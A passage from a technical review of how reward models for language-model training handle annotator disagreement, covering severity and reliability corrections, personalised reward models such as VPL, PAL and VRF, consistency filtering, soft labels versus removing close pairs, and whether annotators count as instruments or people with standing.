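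The amount of a feature, such as length, in the answers doesn't show whether a correction has gone too far. R-DPO, an existing length correction, removed 77% to 89% of the extra length on MultiPref, more than the bias parameters did. Ferrara and colleagues compared how well each model predicted annotators' choices on pairs that differed clearly in length and on other pairs. Ordinary DPO did better on the pairs that differed in length, which suggests that it had learned to favour long answers. R-DPO did worse on those pairs, so it had probably started to favour short answers. With bias parameters, the smaller model did almost equally well on both kinds of pair.

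The penalty β on moving away from the initial language model also needs adjusting before the comparison. Suppose a developer replaces the reward r with αr + b. The language model then maximises

average of (αr + b) − β × divergence = α [average of r − (β/α) × divergence] + b

The offset b has no effect on training, and a slope of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β. Raj reports that a language model trained on uncorrected rewards collapsed as it moved away from its starting point, while one trained on calibrated rewards did not. If calibration made the rewards smaller, a larger β might have prevented the collapse just as well. To rule this out, a developer should tune β separately for each reward model and compare language models that have moved equally far from the starting point.

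## Reward models that learn each annotator's preferences

Corrections for severity and scale use, such as Raj's, normally leave every rater with the same ranking of responses, so they can't represent one annotator who wants short answers and another who wants detailed ones. Several research groups have built reward models that can represent such differences, mostly to personalise chatbots for their users. These models estimate the individual preferences in the earlier rater equation, but they usually learn the features from the data instead of using a list supplied by the developer.

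### Two raters and three models

Suppose two annotators, a detail rater and a brevity rater, judge the same mix of pairs. In half of the pairs, a correct answer is paired with a wrong one of the same length, and both annotators pick the correct answer 73% of the time. In the other half, a detailed answer is paired with a short one, and both answers are correct. The detail rater picks the detailed answer 73% of the time, and the brevity rater picks it 27% of the time. The detail rater has judged 200 pairs and the brevity rater 100. The table shows how often each model predicts that each annotator will pick the correct or the detailed answer.

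| | Detail rater, correct answer | Detail rater, detailed answer | Brevity rater, correct answer | Brevity rater, detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 73% | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Severity model | 73% | 58% | 73% | 58% |
| Reliability model | 73% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Feature-weight model | 73% | 73% | 73% | 27% |

Suppose one annotator prefers detailed answers and another prefers short ones. If both rate a detailed answer and a short one, the first might give them 5 and 3 and the second 3 and 5. Both annotators average 4, so a model that adjusts only for severity estimates the same severity for each. When they compare the two answers directly, severity shifts both scores equally and cancels out, so the model predicts the same preference for both annotators.

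The reliability model treats the brevity rater as a guesser, as it did the thirty raters who preferred short answers in the earlier example. Its best fit gives the detail rater a reliability of 1 and the brevity rater a reliability of 0, but only because the detail rater judged more pairs.

A feature-weight model gives each rater one weight for correctness and another for detail. It recovers a correctness weight of 1 for both raters, and a detail weight of 1 for the detail rater and −1 for the brevity rater. The brevity rater's detail weight, estimated from 50 choices about detail, has a standard error of 0.32, which is small enough to establish that the weight is negative.

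The developer can then average the raters' weights to get a common reward, which gives correctness a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0. An ordinary pooled model would give detail a weight of 0.31, again because the rater who prefers detail judged more pairs.

### Shared features with individual weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this design with features that the network learns. Rater j's reward for a response is

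r_j(x,y) = w_j · φ(x,y)

where φ is a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and response, and w_j holds the rater's weights. For each comparison, training reduces

loss = −log σ(w_j · [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)])

by adjusting both the network and that rater's weights. For a new rater, the developer freezes the network and fits only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

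Barreto and colleagues simulated 120 raters whose average preferences came in opposite pairs. A reward model that ignored rater identity did no better than chance on held-out users, because the opposing choices cancelled out. In another test, the simulated raters cared about length, adjectives, alliteration and words repeated from the prompt. The feature model predicted held-out users' choices with 80% to 90% accuracy. The team then fitted weights to 30 comparisons from a user who liked long answers that repeated the prompt's words, and used those weights to pick the best of 40 responses. Excluding ties, this user would have preferred that response to the common reward model's pick 66% of the time.

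These simulations suited the method, since every rater chose by a weighted sum of features and never made a mistake. Personalisation also helped users little when their tastes were close to the average.

The learned features have no predefined meanings. Doubling a feature and halving every annotator's weight on it leaves all predictions unchanged, as does mixing several features and adjusting the weights to match. A developer therefore can't assume that the third weight, for example, measures a preference for longer responses. *FaST* (2025) avoids this problem by using frozen models to score responses on explicit features, so only the weights need to be learned.

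Some versions restrict the weights, such as LoRe, which requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, according to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). The brevity rater then can't have a weight of −1 on detail, so the network has to learn a separate reward for brevity. A careless rater is also hard to represent, because the weights can't all shrink towards zero.

### Latent user variables

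Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), summarises each person in a short list of numbers, z. One network, the encoder, takes some of the person's comparisons and returns a probability distribution for z. Another, the decoder, takes a prompt, a response and z, and returns a reward r(x,y,z). Each training step draws a z from the person's distribution and reduces

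loss = −log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + β × divergence of the distribution from a standard normal

This β is separate from the one in language-model training. It pulls the estimates for annotators with little data towards a common starting point, much as partial pooling does. The encoder needs only a few comparisons from a new annotator, with no further fitting.

The decoder can also learn to ignore z. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this problem in VPL and proposes a remedy, SPL. Kim and Kim simulated users who each cared about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The table shows accuracy with an eight-billion-parameter model.

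| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, VPL's encoder gave everyone nearly the same z. With two types, 91% of the numbers in z varied between users, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Variation in z therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned anything useful about people.

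SPL reverses all of a user's choices and trains the encoder to return the opposite z for the reversed set. This stops the encoder from ignoring the choices, but the same training applies to choices made at random, so a guesser's accidental pattern also gets a z.

*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, uses a more informative check, comparing results from each person's own z with results after z values are shuffled between people. If someone answered by guessing, their own z should predict their held-out choices no better than another person's z would.

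### Prototypes and mixtures

*PAL* (2024) places responses and people in the same space and models each person as preferring the response closer to their ideal point. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that psychometricians and political scientists have long used such ideal-point models. In one version of PAL, each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes. Training adjusts the space, the prototypes and each person's weights together, but adding a new person requires learning only their weights.

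This is closer to the feature-weight model than it looks. Let g be a response's position. If reward is minus the squared distance to the ideal point, the reward gap is

r_j(A) − r_j(B) = |g(B)|² − |g(A)|² + 2m_j · [g(A) − g(B)]

The first two terms are the same for everyone, and the last is a set of individual feature weights equal to 2m_j. The shared terms let the model represent a preference for a medium length over either extreme. However, as Barreto and colleagues point out, an average of prototypes can't lie outside their range. If the prototypes prefer 100 and 400 words, the model can't represent someone who prefers 30.

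*P-GenRM* (2026) also groups users around prototypes, partly to reduce noise in individual estimates and partly to help with new users who have given little feedback. *MiCRo* (2025) instead assumes that each judgement comes from one of K groups, with shares π_k that depend on the prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k π_k(x) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

Training adjusts the group rewards and shares to make the recorded choices more probable.

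Identifiers help show whether such groups exist. If half of all raters are like the detail rater and half are like the brevity rater, the detailed answer wins 50% of the time, as it would if everyone guessed. But two choices by the same person on different pairs of this kind will favour the same style 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns directions of preference without identifiers. This protects privacy, but the developer can no longer check whether contradictory choices came from two people or one careless person.

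### Reward distributions

Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. In the version with normal distributions, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training again makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. A wide distribution can reveal hidden context, meaning something that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as who made them.

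The model can't predict who will prefer which response. Kim and Kim tested it on simulated users who disagreed only about cats and dogs as pets. It reached 62% accuracy with a three-billion-parameter model, compared with 57% for plain Bradley-Terry and over 99% for VPL.

Comparisons alone don't determine the distributions either, since doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* solves this by collecting judgments of whether a response exceeds each of two fixed levels. Suppose the levels are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The extra spread could come from people with different tastes or from people who answer carelessly.

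### Results with real annotators

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) provide one of the broadest recent comparisons in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Their method, VRF, combines an encoder with shared features. The table gives accuracy averaged over people in the training data and new people. The simulated users come from PersonalLLM, which builds them by combining existing reward models.

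| Method | Simulated users, very diverse | OpenAI summaries, 150 pairs per person | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

On real annotators, the best personalised method beats a single common reward by only about two points, and several older methods do worse than the common reward. Even the "very diverse" simulated users can't disagree much, because a model that ignores their identities predicts 90% of their choices.

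VRF's advantage on PRISM depends on moving its prediction towards 50% when a person's weights are spread over features that point in different directions. When Lee and colleagues removed this adjustment, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below plain Bradley-Terry. The adjustment also made the predicted probabilities more accurate, with an average error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 under plain Bradley-Terry.

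Personalisation can also fail for new users. PReF, another feature-weight method in the comparison, scored 94.4% on the very diverse simulated users it was trained on. On new simulated users it scored 81.1%, below the common reward's 90.5%.

Public data limit how well reward models can learn each annotator's preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports that PRISM has 1,287 usable participants with about six conversations each, while the OpenAI summary dataset has 40 annotators with about 3,750 pairs each. PRISM therefore gives little information about each person, and the OpenAI dataset has few people from whom to learn how tastes vary. The paper's method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns a starting point that can be adapted to a new user with a few comparisons.

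### Comparison with Rasch-type models

| Model | What varies by rater | Can rankings differ? | Judgements per rater | New raters | Interpretability | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch | Severity, sometimes thresholds | No | About 25 for severity, 70 or more for seven-point thresholds | Average severity | High | Estimated quality |
| Reliability model | One multiplier | Only by complete reversal | 100 or more | Average reliability | High, but minority tastes look like error | Shared reward |
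| Feature weights | One weight per feature | Yes | About 30 in simulations | Fit weights to a few choices | High if the features have names | Reward with average weights |
| Latent variable | The list z | Yes | A few pairs | Run the encoder on a few choices | Low | Average reward over many people's z |
| Prototypes or mixtures | Position between prototypes, or nothing in MiCRo | Yes, with prototypes | One to nine in tests on PRISM | Estimate position from a few choices | Moderate | Average over people or groups |
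| Reward distribution | Nothing | No | None | No change | Shows where people disagree, not who | Mean, or a low percentile for caution |

The personalised models rely on patterns learned from other people, so they mostly assign a rater with three judgements the preferences of similar raters. Their smaller numbers therefore don't mean that they measure individuals more precisely.

Most personalised models are meant to serve individuals, so they don't produce a common reward. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) is an exception that estimates a consensus and personal preferences together. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* instead uses the personal reward models as candidates for a jury. Estimating each person's preferences doesn't settle how much those preferences should count.

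### When carelessness looks like a preference

A flexible annotator model can fit a false preference to careless ratings, whereas a reliability model can misclassify a real preference as carelessness. Suppose somebody guesses on 20 pairs and the model fits eight independent feature weights, where each feature differs by one unit between the responses. The true weights are all zero, but each estimate has a standard error of at least 0.45. The largest estimate will typically be around 0.8 in magnitude, close to the detail rater's real weight of 1. Partial pooling reduces this false preference without removing it. For example, it roughly halves the estimate if true weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.5.

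*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows that a network can also learn an apparent preference from noise. Half of the labels in a public preference dataset were swapped at random, so that they contained no information about which response people preferred. A reward model trained on them still tended to score longer responses higher. Its scores correlated with length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels, though the paper seems to use different kinds of correlation for the two figures. This reward model was shared across annotators, but one fitted to a single careless annotator could learn a false preference in the same way.

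An annotator's habit of favouring one position creates a false preference when response features are correlated with position. If the longer response comes first in 70% of pairs, an annotator who always picks the first response will seem to have a weight of 0.85 on length. This weight doesn't shrink with more data. Randomising the order and adding a position term to the model would remove the false preference.

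Halo is harder to detect because it can depend on the response itself. A rater who believes fluent answers are more accurate makes the same choices as one who knowingly values fluency over accuracy. If a developer shows both raters a reliable fact-check and asks them to choose again, only the first should switch to the accurate answer.

Similar tests can distinguish four raters who all appear to like long answers.

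| Reason for the apparent preference | Same pair, same order | Same pair, order swapped | Answer padded with empty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values detail | Usually the same choice | Usually the same choice | Doesn't favour the padded version |
| Uses length as a shortcut | Usually the same choice | Usually the same choice | Favours the padded version |
| Always picks the first response | Same choice | Changes choice | Favours whichever comes first |
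| Guesses | Changes about half the time | Changes about half the time | No preference |

Repeated judgments alone can't distinguish the first two raters, because a rater can apply a shortcut as consistently as a value. Accuracy on held-out choices can't distinguish them either, because it improves when a model learns any stable habit.

Many of the usual benchmarks can't expose these mistakes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of personalised reward models, tests methods on three widely used benchmarks, all with simulated users. The simulations build in real differences in taste, so a model that treats every difference as a preference is penalised little. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some responses from human annotators reflect no underlying preference, and that this varies with the task and content as well as the person.

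### Estimating reliability and preferences together

An obvious remedy is to include both kinds of parameter:

P_j(A preferred to B) = σ(a_j [r(A) − r(B) + v_j · (f(A) − f(B))])

Here a_j is rater j's reliability, and v_j is how much quality rater j would give up for one more unit of each feature. Suppose quality means correctness, and four raters have the following fitted weights.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on detail | Reliability a | Trade-off v |
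|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The third rater has the same taste as the first but chooses less consistently. The fourth could be an unreliable rater with a very strong taste for detail, or a reliable one who cares less about correctness. The choices fit both descriptions equally well, and the first description appears in the table only because of the assumption that everybody values correctness equally.

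Economists face the same problem in models of consumer choice. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show that choices identify only the product of reliability and the feature weights. A model in which both vary can fit better because it allows a more flexible range of weights. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, add that if only reliability varies in the model, differences in taste will appear as differences in reliability, as happened with the brevity rater.

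Hess and Train also explain that people's choices look random when they care about something the model leaves out. Hidden repeats can distinguish these people from careless raters. A model can use the repeats if it includes a term for each combination of rater and pair that stays the same when the rater sees the pair again. Variation in that term reflects stable reasons outside the listed features, and the remaining variation is error.

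Hess and Rose likewise expect separation to be possible when an additional measurement depends on reliability. For preference data, this could be a set of questions with known answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead fixes part of the formula for reliability in advance. This makes the estimates unique but relies on an assumption rather than evidence.

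Another approach is to estimate reliability within groups. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes NUTMEG, a model that estimates annotators' competence and the right labels separately for each demographic group. The model can then treat differences between groups as opinion while still treating differences within a group as error. This works only if people in a group share the relevant tastes. A rater who prefers brevity would still look incompetent in a group that mostly likes detail. Demographics were a poor guide to scale use in PRISM, where Raj tested six characteristics and found only one clear effect, which was that gender explained 1.8% of the variation in raters' offsets.

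No published study appears to compare a reliability model, a feature-weight model and a combination of the two for training reward models. Recent comparisons of personalised models use plain Bradley-Terry as the main baseline and include no model with a reliability parameter for each rater. The closest comparison is in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which fits all three kinds of model to ten datasets of consumer choices. Because of the problem Hess and Rose describe, even if one model clearly fit best there, that wouldn't show whether people differed in reliability or in taste.

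A suitable experiment would need about as many judgements as MultiPref has, though with more repeats and known answers:

1. Have 200 annotators judge 200 pairs each, assigned at random and shown in random order. Include 30 hidden repeats, 30 known-answer questions and 20 pairs that differ only in empty padding.
2. Train the same network with no rater parameters, with reliabilities, with feature weights, and with both. Use partial pooling in each of the last three and a position term in all four.
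3. Compare how well the models predict held-out choices by the same annotators and, after fitting to 20 choices, by new ones.
4. Leave the repeats out of training and check whether estimated reliabilities predict how often each annotator makes the same choice twice.
5. Test each common reward on factual pairs that played no part in training.
6. Replace 20 annotators' choices with guesses and another 20 annotators' choices with "always first", then refit the models and see which ones report new preferences.

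If feature weights predict new choices better but also assign strong preferences to annotators who were guessing, the developer needs both feature weights and a reliability parameter for each annotator. If the combined model predicts no better than feature weights alone, and its reliability estimates don't match how consistently annotators answer repeated comparisons, the reliability parameter has only recorded differences in taste as differences in reliability.

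## Deciding which disagreement to correct and which to keep

A rater model can describe a disagreement without showing what a developer should do about it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother, and the reply is sympathetic but offers little practical advice. Ten annotators score the reply for helpfulness from 1 to 7. Five give it a 6 and five give it a 3. The developer can check four possible explanations, in this order.

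| Check | Sign of this explanation | Action in training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | An annotator changes their answer on hidden repeats | Down-weight that annotator; if most annotators change their answers on this item, treat it as a near-tie |
| Instructions and interpretation | Annotators define the criterion differently, or agree once the developer clarifies it | Repair the task and collect new judgements |
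| Scale use | An annotator ranks responses as others do but gives different scores, also on anchors | Adjust for severity and thresholds |
| Stable rater-specific preference | An annotator takes the same side on similar items | Keep a soft label, or model separate preferences if the chatbot can adapt to its users |

A soft label is a target probability, such as 0.6, in place of a single winner.

The order of the checks matters because each relies on the earlier ones. An annotator who answers at random has no stable interpretation or preference to detect. One who thinks "helpful" means "gives practical steps" will look severe when scoring sympathetic replies. A severe annotator will seem to dislike a reply even if they rank it as highly as anyone else does. A single score can't distinguish these explanations, so most of the evidence has to come from hidden repeats, anchors and similar replies.

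In this example, one of the five low scorers gives the reply a 6 when shown it again. Two others change their 3 to a 6 once the instructions explain that emotional support counts as help. A fourth also gives a 3 to anchors that everyone else scores 6. Only the fifth understands the instructions, scores the anchors normally and consistently prefers practical replies, so what looked like an even split is one rater in ten disagreeing with the rest.

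### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should test whether answers reflect real preferences before combining them. They compared ratings that the same annotator gave to similar prompts, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.91%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.66%) were inconsistent.

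These figures don't measure how often annotators contradict themselves. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 annotators, and four of the pairs differ in meaning. For example, one prompt about cruelty to a cat asks for more graphic detail than the other. In 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies (44%), the annotator sensibly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. On the three pairs with the same meaning, scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, which is a better estimate.

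In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and many of the other 71 may therefore have deserved different scores. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the analysis includes. In a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, it was 55%.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all identical.

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested action |
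|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or down-weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about Kanye West as a role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
| Task error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

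The shares don't apply to annotations in general, because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency. The categories also depend partly on the type of content, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you fell into the first one. An opinion formed on the spot can still be useful. If someone would choose A over B 75% of the time, a soft label of 0.75 describes that weak preference well.

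### Why filtering for consistency selects harsh raters

To study the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within each type by the variance expected for random sets of that annotator's ratings. They called annotators with a high ratio inconsistent.

The ratio measures how uniformly an annotator rates the requests within a theme. An annotator who carefully separates mild from serious requests gets a higher ratio than one who gives them all a 90. The ratio doesn't measure whether an annotator would give the same answer again, because no prompt appears twice in this calculation.

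This filter flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, as mentioned earlier. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the rest, so the filter also selected for severity. The paper's abstract presents this gap as a 13-point shift in mean ratings due to filtering, but removing one half of the annotators would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

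Severity alone could produce many of the flips. If the prompts' typical ratings were spread evenly across the scale, raising them all by 6.6 points would push about 7% of prompts past the 50-point cut-off, even if the remaining annotators were no more reliable. In simulated panels of five, majorities flipped for 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half voted. Removing a random half of the annotators, and separately adjusting for severity before filtering, would show how many flips come from better measurement.

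One possible reason the consistent annotators were harsher is that they regard whole categories of request as unacceptable. Another is that the others may be less careful, since guesses spread evenly over the scale average 50. If attentive annotators average 70, someone who guesses on 65% of prompts will average 57.

The third possibility is that harsh annotators reach the top of the scale and can't rate more serious prompts any higher. Suppose a moderate annotator rates three prompts in a serious theme 60, 80 and 100, and three in a mild theme 0, 20 and 40. A harsh annotator sees the same differences but rates every prompt 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100. All the serious prompts then get 100, which leaves no variance within that theme. But the ceiling also reduces the harsh annotator's overall variance, which raises the ratio for mild themes.

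| Themes | Moderate annotator's average ratio | Harsh annotator's average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two serious, one mild | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| One serious, two mild | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The ceiling therefore makes harsh annotators look more consistent only if most themes are serious. Pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning show a similar pattern at the bottom of the scale. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 89% of the time for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, which averaged 6. For questions about finding weaknesses in software, which averaged about 49, they were that close 63% of the time. People have little reason to disagree about harmless questions, so the end of the scale may not have caused the agreement. Repeating the analysis on prompts with ratings near the middle would be a better test.

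Inconsistency also varied more between themes than between annotators (variances of 0.036 and 0.008). Some themes contain a wider range of harm, but unclear questions may also contribute, and removing annotators wouldn't fix those. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models. For now, it seems safer to down-weight annotators who change their answers on hidden repeats than to remove half the workforce based on this ratio.

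### When groups read a criterion differently

Hidden repeats can't detect a difference in interpretation, because one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both will be self-consistent. Psychometricians look for such differences with tests for differential item functioning (DIF). An exam question shows DIF if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For preference data, the equivalent is a criterion that two groups of raters apply differently to responses of the same quality.

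Suppose doctors and laypeople judge whether medical answers are acceptable on three criteria. For a pass-or-fail judgement, the Rasch model with an added DIF term δ is

log odds of passing = r − d − s − δ

where δ depends on the rater's group and the criterion. The table shows how often each group passes an answer with a quality of 1, when all three criteria have a difficulty of 0.

| Group | Accuracy | Clarity | Helpfulness |
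|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Doctors | 62% | 62% | 38% |

The doctors are half a logit harsher on accuracy and clarity, which is ordinary severity. They are harsher on helpfulness by a further logit, and this extra gap is differential item functioning (DIF). The DIF is uniform if the extra gap is the same at every level of quality. If the gap grows, shrinks or changes direction as quality rises, the DIF is non-uniform, and the groups also differ in how closely their scores follow quality. A logistic regression with quality, group and their interaction as predictors can test for both.

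The result depends on an assumption about the other criteria, because the same percentages would appear if the doctors were 1.5 logits harsher overall and one logit more lenient on accuracy and clarity. The analyst therefore needs at least one criterion that both groups are known to read the same way.

DIF also doesn't show why the groups differ. Doctors may think a helpful answer has to mention risks, they may notice dangerous omissions that laypeople miss, or they may share the laypeople's definition but value caution more. The developer can clarify the definition and have both groups judge the answers again. If the gap closes, the groups probably interpreted the definition differently. If it remains, the developer still has to find out whether it comes from expertise or values. Comparing groups also misses differences within a group and misreadings that both groups share.

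### Majority labels, soft labels, weights and removal

Some disagreement will remain after these checks. Suppose six of ten raters choose A over B.

| Treatment | Target probability for A | Reward gap from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Reliability weights, with the four dissenters at half weight | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Removal | None | Undetermined |

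Training on all ten votes separately has the same effect as training on the soft label, because the average of the ten losses equals the soft-label loss. A developer therefore loses the information about how raters split only by merging the votes into one winner.

Majority labels are especially unreliable when there are few raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so about half of the expert labels would depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

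#### Evidence for soft labels

In experiments on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs with increasingly detailed labels. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs differ from the training data.

| Labels | Llama model | Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
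| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On pairs like those in the training data, exact probabilities gained less than one point over win-or-loss labels. All the probabilities came from a larger reward model, and the researchers randomly sampled the coarser labels from them. The experiment therefore shows that picking a single winner wastes information when the true probability is known. Real vote shares are much less precise. With four raters, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 24 percentage points.

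Making a quarter of the training pairs ties raised the Gemma model's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% but barely changed the Llama model's. Making half of them ties slightly lowered both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* discards evenly split pairs when it creates soft labels, although an even split is direct evidence that the reward gap is close to zero.

Soft labels can also make a model less certain where people agree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, found that soft labels improved the models' match with annotators on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. The models were only slightly better than a word-frequency baseline at identifying which comments were contested.

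#### Evidence for removing close pairs

The strongest evidence for removal comes from Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained an initial reward model on human preferences, kept the pairs with the largest reward gaps under that model, and trained a new reward model on those pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting language model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses.

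| Training data for the reward model | OpenLLaMA 3B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 64.8% | 80.1% | 64.3% |
| Best random subset | 61.5% | 80.5% | 68.8% |
| Best subset with large gaps | 69.9% | 89.8% | 75.0% |

The gains are large, but pair accuracy hardly changed. Lin and colleagues report a rise in "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the chosen response. This number increases whenever reward gaps grow, so the rise doesn't show that the probabilities became more accurate. Larger gaps also act like a smaller penalty β, so part of the gains may come from this effect unless the team retuned β for each reward model.

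The theoretical argument for removing close pairs is that a single vote misrepresents them. But a single vote on a 60–40 pair is noisy rather than biased, because votes on many such pairs would still split 60–40. A soft label or more data would address the noise without removing the pairs.

The filter also can't distinguish noise from a difference in taste. In the earlier example of 100 raters who split 70 to 30 over detail, a pooled reward model gave detailed answers a much smaller advantage than it gave correct ones. If the filter kept only the half of the pairs with the largest gaps, it would remove every pair about detail, and the new reward model would learn nothing about either group's taste. Lin and colleagues saw performance fall when they kept less than about half of the data, and suggest the remaining preferences were too simple.

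Experiments with DPO also give some support for removal. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) dropped pairs in which an independent reward model scored the rejected response above the preferred one, and results improved on almost all benchmarks. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that DPO worked worst on pairs with similar AI ratings. The same pairs helped when the team used them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the higher-rated response. This shows that the higher-rated responses were worth imitating, but not that they were better than the responses they were paired with.

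#### Weighting and narrower filters

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine weighting with removal. For each annotator, they estimate the probability of every possible answer given the pair's unobserved true preference. They drop pairs whose most probable true preference is a tie, and give the others a DPO weight based on how strongly reliable annotators agree:

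weight = ½ [tanh(s / λ) + 1]

Here s is 1 when the annotators are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split, and λ sets how steeply the weight rises with s. The weight never falls below one half, so contested pairs are only mildly down-weighted. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods, but they assume each pair has one true preference, so careful annotators in the minority can still look unreliable.

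A narrower filter removes only clear errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops logical contradictions and treats the remaining variation as real ambiguity, such as when two annotators both prefer the first response but one labels the pair "good, normal" and the other "good, bad". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps more of the disagreement by training several reward models to reflect the share of annotators who prefer each response.

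None of these experiments separates careless disagreement from differences in taste. Removing close pairs is easiest to defend when raters are judging against a defined standard and change their answers when they see the same pair again. If each rater gives the same answer again, soft labels preserve more of the raters' judgments than removing the pairs does.

### Measuring instruments or people with standing

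Whether a consistent disagreement is an error also depends on whether the raters are measuring instruments for a standard that somebody else has defined or people whose own views should count. Coyne's three roles for annotators are to extend the designers' judgement, to provide evidence and to exercise authority. Annotators who extend the designers' judgement or provide evidence about facts are instruments. Those who exercise authority are people whose own views should count, and those who provide evidence about their community's views fall in between. Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of question.

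| Question | Role of annotators | Treatment of consistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medicine dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Check the fact or ask experts |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgement | Correct towards the designers' choice |
| Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | Evidence about community views | Keep the share of people on each side |
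| Should the chatbot take a side in a political dispute? | Authority | Use a representative panel and justify the voting rule |

The purpose of severity correction depends on what the raters' scores are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure responses against a defined standard, a harsh rater's scores are wrong, and the correction should move them to that standard. This requires anchor items scored by the people who set the standard. Correcting to the average rater would leave any error the raters share in the rewards.

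If raters are entitled to a say, their severity may be part of their view. Kennedy and colleagues call the severity parameter in their hate speech model the annotator's "perspective". *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) likewise interprets Rasch scores as people's tendency to label content as hateful, without assuming that any label is correct.

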